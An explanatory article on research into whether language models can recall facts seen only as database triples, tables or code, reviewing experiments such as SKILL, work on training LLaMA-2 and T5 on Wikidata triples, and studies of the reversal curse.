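# Can language models answer questions about facts they saw only as triples, tables or code?

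## What it means to see a fact only in structured form

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and whatever it can tell a user without looking anything up comes from that collection. Much of the collection is prose, but it also includes tables from web pages, files of records from public databases, and facts that programmers typed into source code. A fact is in structured form when it appears as a database record, a table row, an entry in a data file or a value in code, rather than as a sentence.

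Some facts may reach a model only in structured form. Researchers have tested whether models can answer ordinary questions about such facts by training them on material that includes Wikidata, a public database of facts, and biographies of invented people. The results matter to anyone who wants to keep a fact out of a model. A developer who removes every sentence that states the fact, but leaves the data files in place, will fail if the model can answer questions from those files.

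### One fact in six forms

Take a country that does not exist, Ostrenna, and give it a capital, Velimar.

| Form | The fact in that form |
|---|---|
| Triple | (Ostrenna, capital, Velimar) |
| CSV row, under the header `country,capital` | `Ostrenna,Velimar` |
| JSON record | `{"country": "Ostrenna", "capital": "Velimar"}` |
| Python dictionary entry | `capitals = {"Ostrenna": "Velimar"}` |
| Sentence | The capital of Ostrenna is Velimar. |
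| Question | What is the capital of Ostrenna? (Answer: Velimar) |

A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and Wikidata stores its facts this way. CSV, short for comma-separated values, is a plain text format with one record per line. JSON puts each field's name next to its value. A Python dictionary pairs keys with values inside a program.

A model trains on these as six different strings of characters. Even the triple has to be written as a string first. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) wrote out each Wikidata triple with labels. In that format, the Ostrenna triple would read "Subject: Ostrenna. Relation: capital. Object:", and the model would have to produce "Velimar".

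The forms also differ in how close a value is to the label that explains it. In the JSON record, the word "capital" comes right before "Velimar". In the CSV file, it appears only in the header, four thousand lines above the four-thousandth row. Developers cut long documents into chunks, which *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) defines as sequences that the model processes independently of one another. The model may therefore see most rows of a long file without the header, and a row like `Ostrenna,Velimar` doesn't show whether Velimar is a capital, a port or a president.

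### What training on one form changes

Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model of the usual kind assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write it as

p(w) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, …, w₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that comes next in the training text more probable. Suppose "Velimar" is a single token. When training reaches the CSV row, the text so far (the prefix) ends in "Ostrenna,", and the penalty is −log p(Velimar | … Ostrenna,). If the model assigns "Velimar" a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9. If repeated training raises the probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.1, and the model has learned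 the row.

The question "What is the capital of Ostrenna?" gives the model a different prefix from the one in the row. Training on the row did not directly raise the probability of "Velimar" after the question. It may have done so indirectly, because the same weights compute both probabilities, and changing them for one prefix alters the output for others. The size of any increase has to be measured by experiment.

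Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this spillover step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the training of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In the main conditions, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each occurrence of a fact in training, repeats included, is an exposure. After every exposure, the probability of the right words jumped, then partly fell as the model trained on other text. The jump was largest for the exact training sentence, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a sentence that combined several statements from the passage. When the researchers reworded the passage at each exposure, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared.

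So some of what a model learns from an English sentence does not carry over even to a paraphrase of it. The gap between a CSV row and a question is presumably larger, but Chang and colleagues did not measure it.

### Storage and extraction

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) illustrates the problem with Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. A model that has memorised his biography can complete the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but may be unable to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" A model that fails this way has stored the fact, since it can reproduce it in the form it saw in training, but cannot extract it, meaning that it cannot give the fact in answer to a request in another form.

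*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) trained a small model on invented facts like the Ostrenna one, all written as "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the facts tested. When given the list entry "- Capital of X:" instead, it got 0.0% right. This is the reverse of the structured case, because the model was trained on sentences and failed on a prompt that looked like a line in a data file, but the obstacle is of the same kind.

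Researchers usually test extraction with closed-book question answering, in which the model gets only the question and must answer from its weights. Having the model complete an ordinary sentence is a similar test. Prose recall means answering a question or completing a sentence correctly with no source text supplied.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned a similar distinction into a measurement, using the names "encoding" and "recall". Let g(q) be the share of a model's gradable answers to a prompt q that are correct. For a fact f they set two conditions:

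- The model encodes f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one prompt that reproduces the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer.
- The model knows f if g(q) > 0.5 for every one of four plain questions, two of them reversed. (For Ostrenna, a reversed question would be "Which country has Velimar as its capital?")

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test but could not recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The test is strict, since a model that fails a single reversed question does not count as knowing the fact. But the facts came from Wikipedia prose, which is about the most favourable source, and the models still failed to recall many of the facts they had stored.

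A wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is absent from a model's weights. Petroni and colleagues tested models on fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Dante was born in ___", using one hand-written template per relation. Because a different template worked better for some relations, they treated their scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge in the models. A fact may not even be stored in a single place in the network. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact when the task format changes.

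### A table in the prompt is an easier test

Chatbots can often answer questions about a table pasted into the prompt, but this shows little about what the model learned in training. The row "Ostrenna,Velimar" is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find it and copy from it.

In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in the technical standards for mobile networks and asked them with and without the table in the prompt. When the prompt gave the table's number and the document's title but not the table itself, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got 40.6% right, against 20% for guessing among five options. With the table in the prompt, it got 91.8% right.

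In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap on reversed facts. They used descriptions of fictional celebrities, some of whose names always came before the description, while others appeared in both orders. In the test, the model had to pick the name that matched a description, for celebrities whose names had always come first. A model with all the material in its prompt scored close to the maximum, but a model trained on the same material scored close to zero, below chance, because it kept choosing other names that had appeared as answers during training.

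Models also make errors when they read facts from the prompt. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on questions about financial spreadsheets, with the full text of the spreadsheets in the prompt. The best configuration answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, and the ten averaged 48.6% on the largest spreadsheet. However, many of the questions required sums, sorting or medians, which aren't needed to look up a capital.

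### Why experimenters invent facts

Ezzakri and colleagues give two possible explanations for the low closed-book score in the mobile-network test. The models may have seen little of the standards in training, or they may have seen the tables and learned them badly. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what was in the training data, which is very hard to find out for real facts.

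The first problem is that real facts rarely appear in only one form. The capital of France is in Wikidata, but also in millions of sentences. He et al. kept only Wikidata subjects that had their own Wikipedia pages, where the same facts probably appear in prose. Their models had already gone through ordinary training before they saw any triples. A correct answer could therefore come from the triple, the article or both.

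Searching the training data can't establish that a fact never appeared in prose, because the fact can be worded in many ways and a search finds only specific strings. Gottesman and colleagues note that a document may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". Adding these aliases to the search brings in documents about the city of Buffalo. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting test questions from the data could likewise leave a similar question, or one in French or broken grammar. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) located reworded duplicates of programming test problems in the training data of the model Olmo 3. None of the standard matching methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates on its own.

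Counts of exposures are also inexact, because researchers mostly count something related to the fact rather than statements of the fact itself. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts sentences that contain both names, so it would count "The night train from Velimar crosses half of Ostrenna" as a statement that Velimar is the capital of Ostrenna. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of a country, adding together variants of its name such as "U.S.A." and "United States". An entity's frequency in a database is also a poor guide to its frequency in training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities occur in Wikidata and in Dolma, a large public training collection.

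Inventing the fact removes most of these worries. No web page lists Velimar as the capital of Ostrenna, so a model that answers correctly more often than chance must have learned the fact in the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people and drew most of their details at random, so that a model could not infer, for example, a birthplace from a university. Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and confirmed that a model without the training scored near chance. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) gave every question about their fictional events to a strong model that had no access to the documents. Their multiple-choice tests used only the questions that this model could not answer.

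Experiments on isolated invented facts may understate what models do with real ones. A real capital is linked to other facts, such as its river, airport and football club, and these links may help a model recall indirectly that it is the capital. Lampinen and colleagues saw a hint of this when models managed some reversals after training on facts that belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge.

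### Three kinds of training

Experimenters put facts into models in three ways, and a result obtained in one way may not carry over to another.

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, and the experimenter chooses every token in its training data, so it cannot have seen the facts before. But it also learns no English beyond what the experiment provides. A network trained only on triples has never seen a question, and it would fail to answer questions about Ostrenna for that reason alone. In their main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained the model on biographies of invented people, then on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested it on the other half.

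Chang and colleagues used continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on plain text, still by next-token prediction. Such a model can already answer questions and has seen thousands of real capital cities in training, so its situation is much closer to that of a commercial model whose training data includes a data file.

Fine-tuning also starts from an existing model but uses a smaller and more specialised set of examples, often questions with their answers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gives the common view that continued pretraining determines what a model knows, while tuning on instructions determines how it responds. In practice, fine-tuning is also used to teach new facts, as Jang and colleagues did. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on labelled examples can mix up learning the facts with learning the format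 of the answers. He and colleagues describe their work on triples as continued training, but they trained the model only to produce the object from the rest of the triple, which looks a lot like fine-tuning on very short questions.

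## T5 trained on Wikidata triples and on matching sentences

In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct comparison of triples with sentences so far. They trained one copy of a model on Wikidata triples and another on sentences stating the same facts, then asked both the same questions. They concluded that triples work about as well as sentences. Their scores roughly show this, but they support a narrower claim than it first appears.

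The model was T5, which Google researchers had released in 2019. T5 is trained to fill in short stretches of web text that have been hidden, rather than to predict the next token. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) had shown that T5 could answer trivia questions from its weights alone after some training on example questions. Nearly all of that knowledge came from prose, and Moiseev and colleagues wanted to see whether a database could add to it.

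They took T5 in three sizes, with about 250 million, 800 million and 11 billion parameters, and compared four versions of each:

- T5 as released.
- T5 with further training on C4, the web text it had originally learned from.
- T5 with further training on 35,697,715 Wikidata triples, mixed half and half with C4.
- T5 with further training on 15,628,486 sentences generated from those triples, mixed with C4 in the same way.

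The second version, a control, received as much extra web text as the last two but no extra facts, so a gain over it can't come from web text alone. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on questions with answers and tested it on other questions.

*Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to BERT and BioBERT, using triples from a medical knowledge graph. Both are older models that also learn by filling in blanks.

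### How the triples became sentences

The sentences came from KELM, a collection that Agarwal, Ge and colleagues built by turning the triples in the English part of Wikidata into sentences (*Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, 2020).

They first needed triples paired with good sentences. For each Wikidata subject, they searched the opening section of its Wikipedia article for sentences containing the object of one of its triples. They then fine-tuned a copy of T5 on the resulting pairs, about 8 million in all, to write the sentence when given the triples. The model's sentences included invented facts. Wikipedia usually gives a person's dates and profession together, so when the model received only the dates of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, it called him an Albanian actor. A short second round of fine-tuning, on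 a small dataset whose sentences matched their triples exactly, reduced such errors.

Agarwal and colleagues then fed the model groups of up to five triples about one subject, scored its output with another model and discarded the worst 1%. The model turned three triples about a novel's prize, its year and its winner into "Harper Lee won the 1961 Pulitzer Prize for Fiction for To Kill a Mockingbird." On a sample of 200 groups, human raters gave the sentences 4.36 out of 5 for meaning and 4.60 for fluency.

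So the sentences state nearly the same facts as the triples, with a few errors. But KELM generally states each fact only once, in a machine-written sentence, whereas a well-known fact appears on the web in hundreds of wordings.

### Hiding one end of a fact

Moiseev and colleagues trained T5 on both collections by hiding a name and having the model supply it. They illustrate this with the film *Pulp Fiction*:

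| Form | What the model saw | What it had to write |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | Pulp Fiction, award received, ___ | Palme d'Or |
| Sentence | Quentin Tarantino won the ___ in 1994 for Pulp Fiction. | Palme d'Or |

The sentence also names the director and the year, which give the model extra clues. At other times the model had to fill in the subject, as in "___, award received, Palme d'Or", where the answer was "Pulp Fiction". It never had to fill in the relation, because a program can't reliably find the words that express a relation in a sentence. For example, a sentence may say that an actor "starred in" a film, "played" a character in it or was "an actor in" it.

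Hiding either end of a triple trains the fact in both directions, which limits how far SKILL's results carry over to other models. Models that predict the next token often fail on reversed facts, as in the celebrity test of Lampinen and colleagues. This failure is known as the reversal curse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four tests of reversal. Models succeeded only when training had explicitly made them predict the name that the reversed question asks for, and even then they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. By contrast, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified one-layer model, learning to fill a blank in one direction can also help in the other. Neither result helps a model that reads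 "Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or" from left to right, because it practises predicting the prize from the film but not the reverse. SKILL's results therefore probably overstate how well such a model would answer "Which films won the Palme d'Or?"

That question has many right answers, which is a drawback of hiding the subject. Training rewards the model for naming one winning film and penalises it for naming any other, even one that also won. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, therefore trained only on blanks with a single correct answer. Although they always hid the object, they still had to drop about 46% of the triples in their first dataset.

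### Small gains on general questions

Moiseev and colleagues scored the models by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording agrees with the answer key. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that exact match had marked wrong, only 62% were really wrong. Some of the rest differed from the key only in phrasing, as "April 15th" does from "April 15". The scores below are therefore better for comparing models than for judging how much any of them knows.

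The tests used four sets of questions. WikiHop consists of questions generated from Wikidata. FreebaseQA pairs trivia questions with triples from Freebase, an older database that Wikidata has largely absorbed. TriviaQA comes from quiz websites and Natural Questions from Google searches, and many of the questions in both can't be answered from Wikidata. For these two, the researchers also made "matched" subsets, keeping a question only if some triple linked its answer to something named in the question.

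These are the scores of the 11-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Test | T5 as released | Extra web text | Triples | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.02 | 44.14 | 47.25 | 45.90 |
| WikiHop | 24.80 | 22.23 | 27.65 | 26.26 |
| TriviaQA | 42.21 | 40.99 | 43.54 | 42.95 |
| TriviaQA, matched | 53.10 | 52.19 | 54.18 | 54.21 |
| Natural Questions | 32.27 | 31.08 | 32.74 | 32.60 |
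| Natural Questions, matched | 43.72 | 40.26 | 44.37 | 44.16 |

The model trained on triples beat the original T5 by 2 to 3 points on the two database-derived tests and by 0.5 to 1.3 points on the others. It never differed from the model trained on sentences by more than 1.4 points. The matched part of Natural Questions has only 462 test questions, and the model trained on triples answered one more of them correctly than the model trained on sentences and three more than the original T5.

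The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The control, which was trained on extra web text from C4, made the largest model worse on every test, perhaps because T5 had already seen C4 too often. On WikiHop, training the largest model on triples raised its score 5.4 points above this control but 2.9 above T5 as released. Moiseev and colleagues argue that larger models benefit more from triples, and they measure the benefit against the control. Against the original T5, the gains on FreebaseQA from the smallest model to the largest are 0.8, 2.4 and 2.2 points, so they barely change after the first increase in size. On WikiHop the gains still rise mildly with size, from 1.8 to 2.3 to 2.9.

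Another weakness of the control is that it used ordinary T5 training, which hides random stretches of text, while the triples gave the model practice in supplying names. Such practice can help even without a database. When Roberts and colleagues continued training the 11-billion-parameter T5 on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates hidden, its score on TriviaQA rose from 42.9 to 51.9. Some of the advantage of triples over web text may therefore come from practice in supplying names rather than from the facts. This objection does not apply to the comparison between triples and sentences, because both versions practised supplying names.

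Wikidata added only 1.3 points on TriviaQA, much less than that 9-point rise. One likely reason is that the largest model was trained only briefly on the triples. To save time, the researchers trained it for 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the smaller models. If it used the same batch size as they did, it went through the triples fewer than one and a half times.

### A large gain on questions about films

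In a second experiment, Moiseev and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter T5 on a much smaller database, WikiMovies, for 100,000 steps, or about 380 passes through it. WikiMovies (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016, *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*) holds 134,741 triples about films, with nine relations such as director, actor and release year.

They tested it on MetaQA, a set of more than 400,000 questions that *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017) built on WikiMovies. A one-hop question needs a single triple ("What films does Paresh Rawal appear in?"). A two-hop question needs two joined triples ("Who are the directors of the films written by Laura Kerr?"), and a three-hop question needs three.

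| Questions | T5 as released | Extra web text | Film triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 24.5 | 23.53 | 71.47 |
| Two-hop | 32.65 | 32.78 | 33.57 |
| Three-hop | 42.31 | 39.66 | 43.41 |

The one-hop score rose by 47 points, nearly tripling. That gain is too large for any choice of baseline or scoring rule to eliminate, and it is the best evidence in SKILL that a model can learn a fact from a triple and use it to answer a question in English.

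Oddly, the original T5 did better on the questions that need more facts, as the other two rows show. It probably wasn't combining facts. Many three-hop questions ask for a genre, a language or a year, which a model has a fair chance of guessing. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* also points out that a system can answer many MetaQA questions by remembering which names appeared together in the training questions. Only 34.5% of the pairs of question entity and answer in the one-hop test are absent from those questions. This shortcut can't explain the one-hop gain, however, since the original T5 was trained on the same questions and scored only 24.5.

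The wording of the questions made the test easier. Miller and colleagues swapped other names into questions that people had written about particular films, so the same patterns recur thousands of times. With 96,106 one-hop practice questions, T5 had ample opportunity to learn which pattern goes with which relation. Questions with unfamiliar wording would have been a harder test of extraction.

### Are triples as good as sentences?

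Training on the film triples produced the large gain, but nobody trained a T5 on sentences made from those triples, so the film experiment can't show whether sentences would have worked as well. In the experiments that did compare triples with sentences, neither helped much. When each form adds only a point or two, the two will look about equally good even if one is better.

Over 500,000 steps, the smaller models went through the triples about 7 times and the sentences about 16 times. But a sentence covers 2.3 triples on average, and each training example hid one name, so the models filled in about seven blanks per triple in either form. The models trained on sentences did see each fact stated more often, but any advantage this gave them didn't show in the scores, so the imbalance is no reason to doubt that the models trained on triples kept up.

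A more serious limit is that SKILL compared triples only with KELM's sentences. Varied wording helps a model carry a fact over to a new phrasing, as Chang and colleagues found, and KELM's wording hardly varies. SKILL therefore shows that triples work about as well as one fixed, machine-written sentence, which is a weaker baseline than ordinary prose. Agarwal and colleagues had found similarly close results with a model that looks up documents before it answers. It answered 40.3% of Natural Questions correctly when it could search Wikipedia plus triples, and 41.5% when it could search Wikipedia plus KELM sentences. That model could read the facts while answering, so the test is weak evidence of what a model remembers from training.

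All the models in SKILL were trained on questions before the test, from 10,487 for the matched part of Natural Questions to more than 100,000 for some parts of MetaQA. The results show that training on questions about some facts lets a model answer questions about others, but not how a model would do if it had learned the triples and had never been trained to answer questions. Training on questions is a realistic condition, since commercial chatbots get plenty of it.

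The strongest objection is that T5 may have already read the same facts in prose. Miller and colleagues kept a film triple only if its names also appeared in Wikipedia articles, and C4 must contain a lot of writing about films. Training on triples may therefore have strengthened what T5 had weakly learned from prose, without teaching it new facts. In the Wikidata experiments, where the gains are small, nothing rules this out. In the film experiment, T5 could answer only about a quarter of the one-hop questions beforehand, and more web text didn't help, so training on triples clearly let it use many facts that it couldn't use before. This doesn't show that T5 could have learned those facts from triples alone. Repeating the test with a newer model would not settle this. In *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Shrestha and Kim (2025) asked GPT-5-mini and two smaller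 models MetaQA questions without giving them the database, and found that the models could already recall well-known facts about popular entities.

### From reciting a triple to answering a question

Moiseev and colleagues did not report how many triples their models could recite, so a model that answered a question wrongly may not have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Misra, dos Santos and Shakeri (2023) measured storage and retrieval separately in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*.

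They trained the 800-million- and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 on about 95,000 Wikidata triples, again mixed with web text. The model saw a subject and a relation, such as "Inception; director", and had to write the object. The larger model could complete 96% of the triples after 27 passes, and the smaller one reached the same level after 54. The researchers then turned the triples into plain questions, such as "Who is the director of Inception?", fine-tuned the models on 83,643 of them and tested them on others:

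| Model | Triples recited | Questions answered | Questions answered without triple training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million parameters | about 96% | 22.7% | 6.2% |
| 11 billion parameters | about 96% | 43.6% | 8.8% |

Training on triples helped both models a great deal, this time on Wikidata facts too. But even the larger model correctly answered fewer than half the questions about facts it could almost always recite. Both models had stored the same share of the triples, but the larger one could answer questions about nearly twice as many. Exact-match scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap between reciting facts and answering questions about them, since it marks "British" wrong when the expected answer is "United Kingdom", but such mismatches would have to be extremely common to explain a gap of 50 points.

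The amount of training on question answering also mattered. In another condition, Misra and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short string of numbers placed before each question. The larger model then answered 31.6% of the questions correctly, and the smaller one only 6.3%, barely more than without the triples.

Triple training hardly improved accuracy on two-hop questions, as in SKILL. After fine-tuning, the larger model answered 13.5% of them correctly with triple training and 12.9% without it. Its accuracy rose to 29.4% when the researchers trained it to write out chains of linked facts, such as a film, its director and the director's birthplace, and to turn each question into the start of such a chain.

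In *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations*, Welz, Flek and Karimi (2025) applied this method to two-hop MetaQA questions with the 800-million-parameter T5. The model picked out the right starting name and relations in about 95% of the test questions. It then filled in the whole chain of facts correctly only 20% of the time, or 25% with a different kind of layer added to the network. The model could usually parse the questions, but it could seldom join two facts that it had learned as separate triples.

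## LLaMA-2 and T5 trained on 46 million Wikidata facts

The earlier experiments used T5, which fills in blanks, whereas most chatbots run on models that predict the next token. Misra et al. checked how many triples their models could recite, but used only about 95,000. He et al. trained both kinds of model on 46 million triples, measured how well the models could recite them, and then asked questions in English.

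The researchers started from a January 2022 copy of Wikidata and removed web addresses, images and map coordinates. Where a subject had several objects for one relation, they kept one at random, so a mother of three would be listed with only one child. The remaining triples covered 10.5 million entities and 2,157 relations. More than 4 million entities appeared only once or twice, while the most common 5% of relations accounted for 40.8 million triples.

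The four models were two sizes of T5, with about 220 million and 770 million parameters, and two sizes of LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 model, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

### More practice on the harder triples

To learn who designed a museum in Munich, a model received this string:

`Subject: Palaeontological Museum, Munich. Relation: architect. Object:`

The model then had to write "Leonhard Romeis". The training loss counted only the object, so the models were never trained to produce a subject or a relation.

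Models learn some triples much sooner than others, and repeating the easy ones wastes computing time. He and colleagues therefore gave each triple a weight equal to its loss, which is the penalty for one token added up over all the tokens of the object:

L = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the string up to "Object:", and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct object. In each round, a program drew 30% of the triples, favouring those with large weights, trained the model on them and updated their weights. For single-token objects, a triple whose object has a probability of 0.001 gets about 65 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9. Every weight started at one million, far above any real loss, so triples not yet used in training came first.

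In a trial on 426,000 triples, the smaller T5 took about 50,000 steps to reproduce 95% of them with ordinary training, but only about 32,000 with this method. The drawback is that the number of exposures for any given fact is unknown. In the main experiment, LLaMA-2 trained for up to 20 rounds and T5 for up to 50. Each triple therefore had an average of at most about 6 exposures for LLaMA-2 and 15 for T5, but the program drew hard triples far more often than easy ones.

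### Reciting common and rare facts

He and colleagues first tested the models on 10,000 of the triples, using the same string as in training. They scored the answers by F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. With P as the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and R as the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that wrote "Leonhard Weber" for "Leonhard Romeis" would score 0.5. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 averaged 81.64% and the larger T5 averaged 63.07%. Because answers could earn partial credit, the share of fully correct answers must have been somewhat lower than these averages. The models were still improving late in training, so neither score is an upper limit.

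The researchers then compared common entities and relations (the top 5% by number of triples) with rare ones (the bottom 15%). Every model recited triples better when they had common entities or relations. The larger T5 outperformed the smaller one on both, especially on rare relations, but the two sizes of LLaMA-2 differed little.

This gap may come from how often the model saw an entity's name, rather than how often it saw each fact. A common entity's name appears in many triples, and probably in much of the model's earlier training text. But each triple was a separate training item, however many its subject had, and harder triples were sampled more often, so a rare fact probably had more exposures than a common one.

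Common relations may also be easier because their objects are easier to guess. One test triple states that Linlithgow Burgh Halls is an instance of a town hall, which a model could work out from the name. A triple with a rare relation states that the Australian National Audit Office is the external auditor of a government department, which is much harder to work out from the name. Some of the recall on common relations is therefore likely to come from correct guesses.

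### The same facts as questions

PopQA is a public set of about 14,000 Wikidata triples turned into English questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The triple (Binary, author, Michael Crichton) becomes "Who is the author of Binary?" The study used a random 80% of the questions for practice and the other 20% for the test.

The researchers saved each model at several points during its training on triples. They then fine-tuned each saved version and each original model on the 11,400 practice questions and tested them on the other 2,900. T5 received only the question, and LLaMA-2 received it between the labels "Question:" and "Answer:".

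Training on triples raised the scores of all four models. He and colleagues call the gain over the original models "sizable", but they published the scores only as curves on a graph. In general, the more of the PopQA triples a model could recite, the better it answered the questions. The closest printed figures are Misra and colleagues' results for T5 on a similar test.

Fine-tuning on questions teaches a model to answer with a short name and to match "Who is the author of" to the relation "author". It may also teach facts. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a comparison of ways to add knowledge by fine-tuning, reports that question-answer pairs are among the most effective formats. The fine-tuning questions covered different facts from the test questions, but they came from the same pool, so a model could learn from them which names are likely answers. The original models were fine-tuned on the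 same questions, so the gain came from the training on triples.

It is harder to say exactly what that training contributed. The models may already have met many of the facts in prose, and the triples may only have made those facts easier to retrieve. SKILL included a version of T5 trained on extra web text and another trained on sentences made from the triples. The study by He and colleagues included neither comparison, so its gain may include a general benefit from practice in producing names, which Roberts and colleagues found for T5.

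The test also doesn't show how often a model could recite a triple but still get the question wrong, because He and colleagues measured both abilities only as averages over the whole set. As in SKILL, every version was trained on questions before the test, so the scores don't show what a model could have answered without that training.

### Facts that the database left out

A person's country of birth can be inferred from their birthplace and the country that place is in. To test whether the models could infer such facts from their triples, He and colleagues used three sets of facts that were absent from the training data.

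The first set contained 350 facts missing from Wikidata, such as the location of the headquarters of Tidö Castle, and people supplied the answers. Training on triples helped a little, but the scores did not keep rising as the models memorised more, and LLaMA-2 did worse than T5. Even the small gain could reflect practice with the prompt format. The trained models received the familiar "Subject: … Relation: … Object:" string, while the original ones had to complete a sentence or answer an awkward question such as "The headquarter of Tidö Castle is in?"

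For the second set, the researchers wrote eight rules for chaining two facts. For example, "place of birth" and "country" give "country of birth", and "father" and "father" give "grandfather". For each rule, they took 150 cases where the data contained both starting facts but not the conclusion. Scores rose as the models trained on triples, then levelled off, although the models kept memorising.

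The third set reversed 1,050 triples, with 150 from each of seven pairs of relations. If the data gave B as A's father, the model had to name A as B's child. Other pairs included "capital" and "capital of", and "part of" and "has part". The models got steadily better at the original triples during training but hardly improved on the reversed ones.

He and colleagues conclude that models find inverse reasoning harder than chaining. Their tests probably exaggerate the difference, because the answer in six of the eight chaining rules is a country or a language. A model has a fair chance of guessing those, while a reversed question may require one name among millions.

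Some reversed questions also have several right answers. A country contains thousands of places, for example, but only one counted as correct. The researchers' data cleaning could have made this worse. They kept one child per parent at random, so a reversed fact could be missing from the data because another child had been kept instead. A model that had learned "Relation: child" for that parent would then name the sibling, and its answer would count as wrong.

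Still, this problem can't explain the whole result. A city is rarely the capital of more than one country, and experiments with cleaner questions have found the same failure.

### A fact learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predicts the next token, on facts about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). They used 30 facts in each order, with 30 wordings per fact.

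| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model's size, using a larger dataset, switching to a question-and-answer format, and adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help. However, models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

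Something similar happens with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to name the child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded for only 33% of the parents, even with ten attempts at each question. They suspect that the training text rarely puts the parent first, but they couldn't check because OpenAI has not published it.

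This seems to happen because a model that reads from left to right is only trained to predict the second name from the first. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Training only on forward facts fills one block of the model's weight matrix but leaves the block that would hold the reversed facts at zero. The model then gives the right answer to a reversed question the same score as every wrong answer, much as Berglund and colleagues observed in GPT-3.

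An alternative explanation is that models don't understand which relations are opposites. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models from scratch on sentences made from invented family triples. For some families, the text gave both directions ("A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"). For others it gave only the first, and the researchers asked "Who is the son of A?" In the best conditions, the models answered more than 95% of these questions correctly, so they had learned how "father" relates to "son". But that question still runs from A to B, like the training sentence. When a question started from B and required A, accuracy dropped sharply. The order of the names caused these failures, and training on both orders reduced them.

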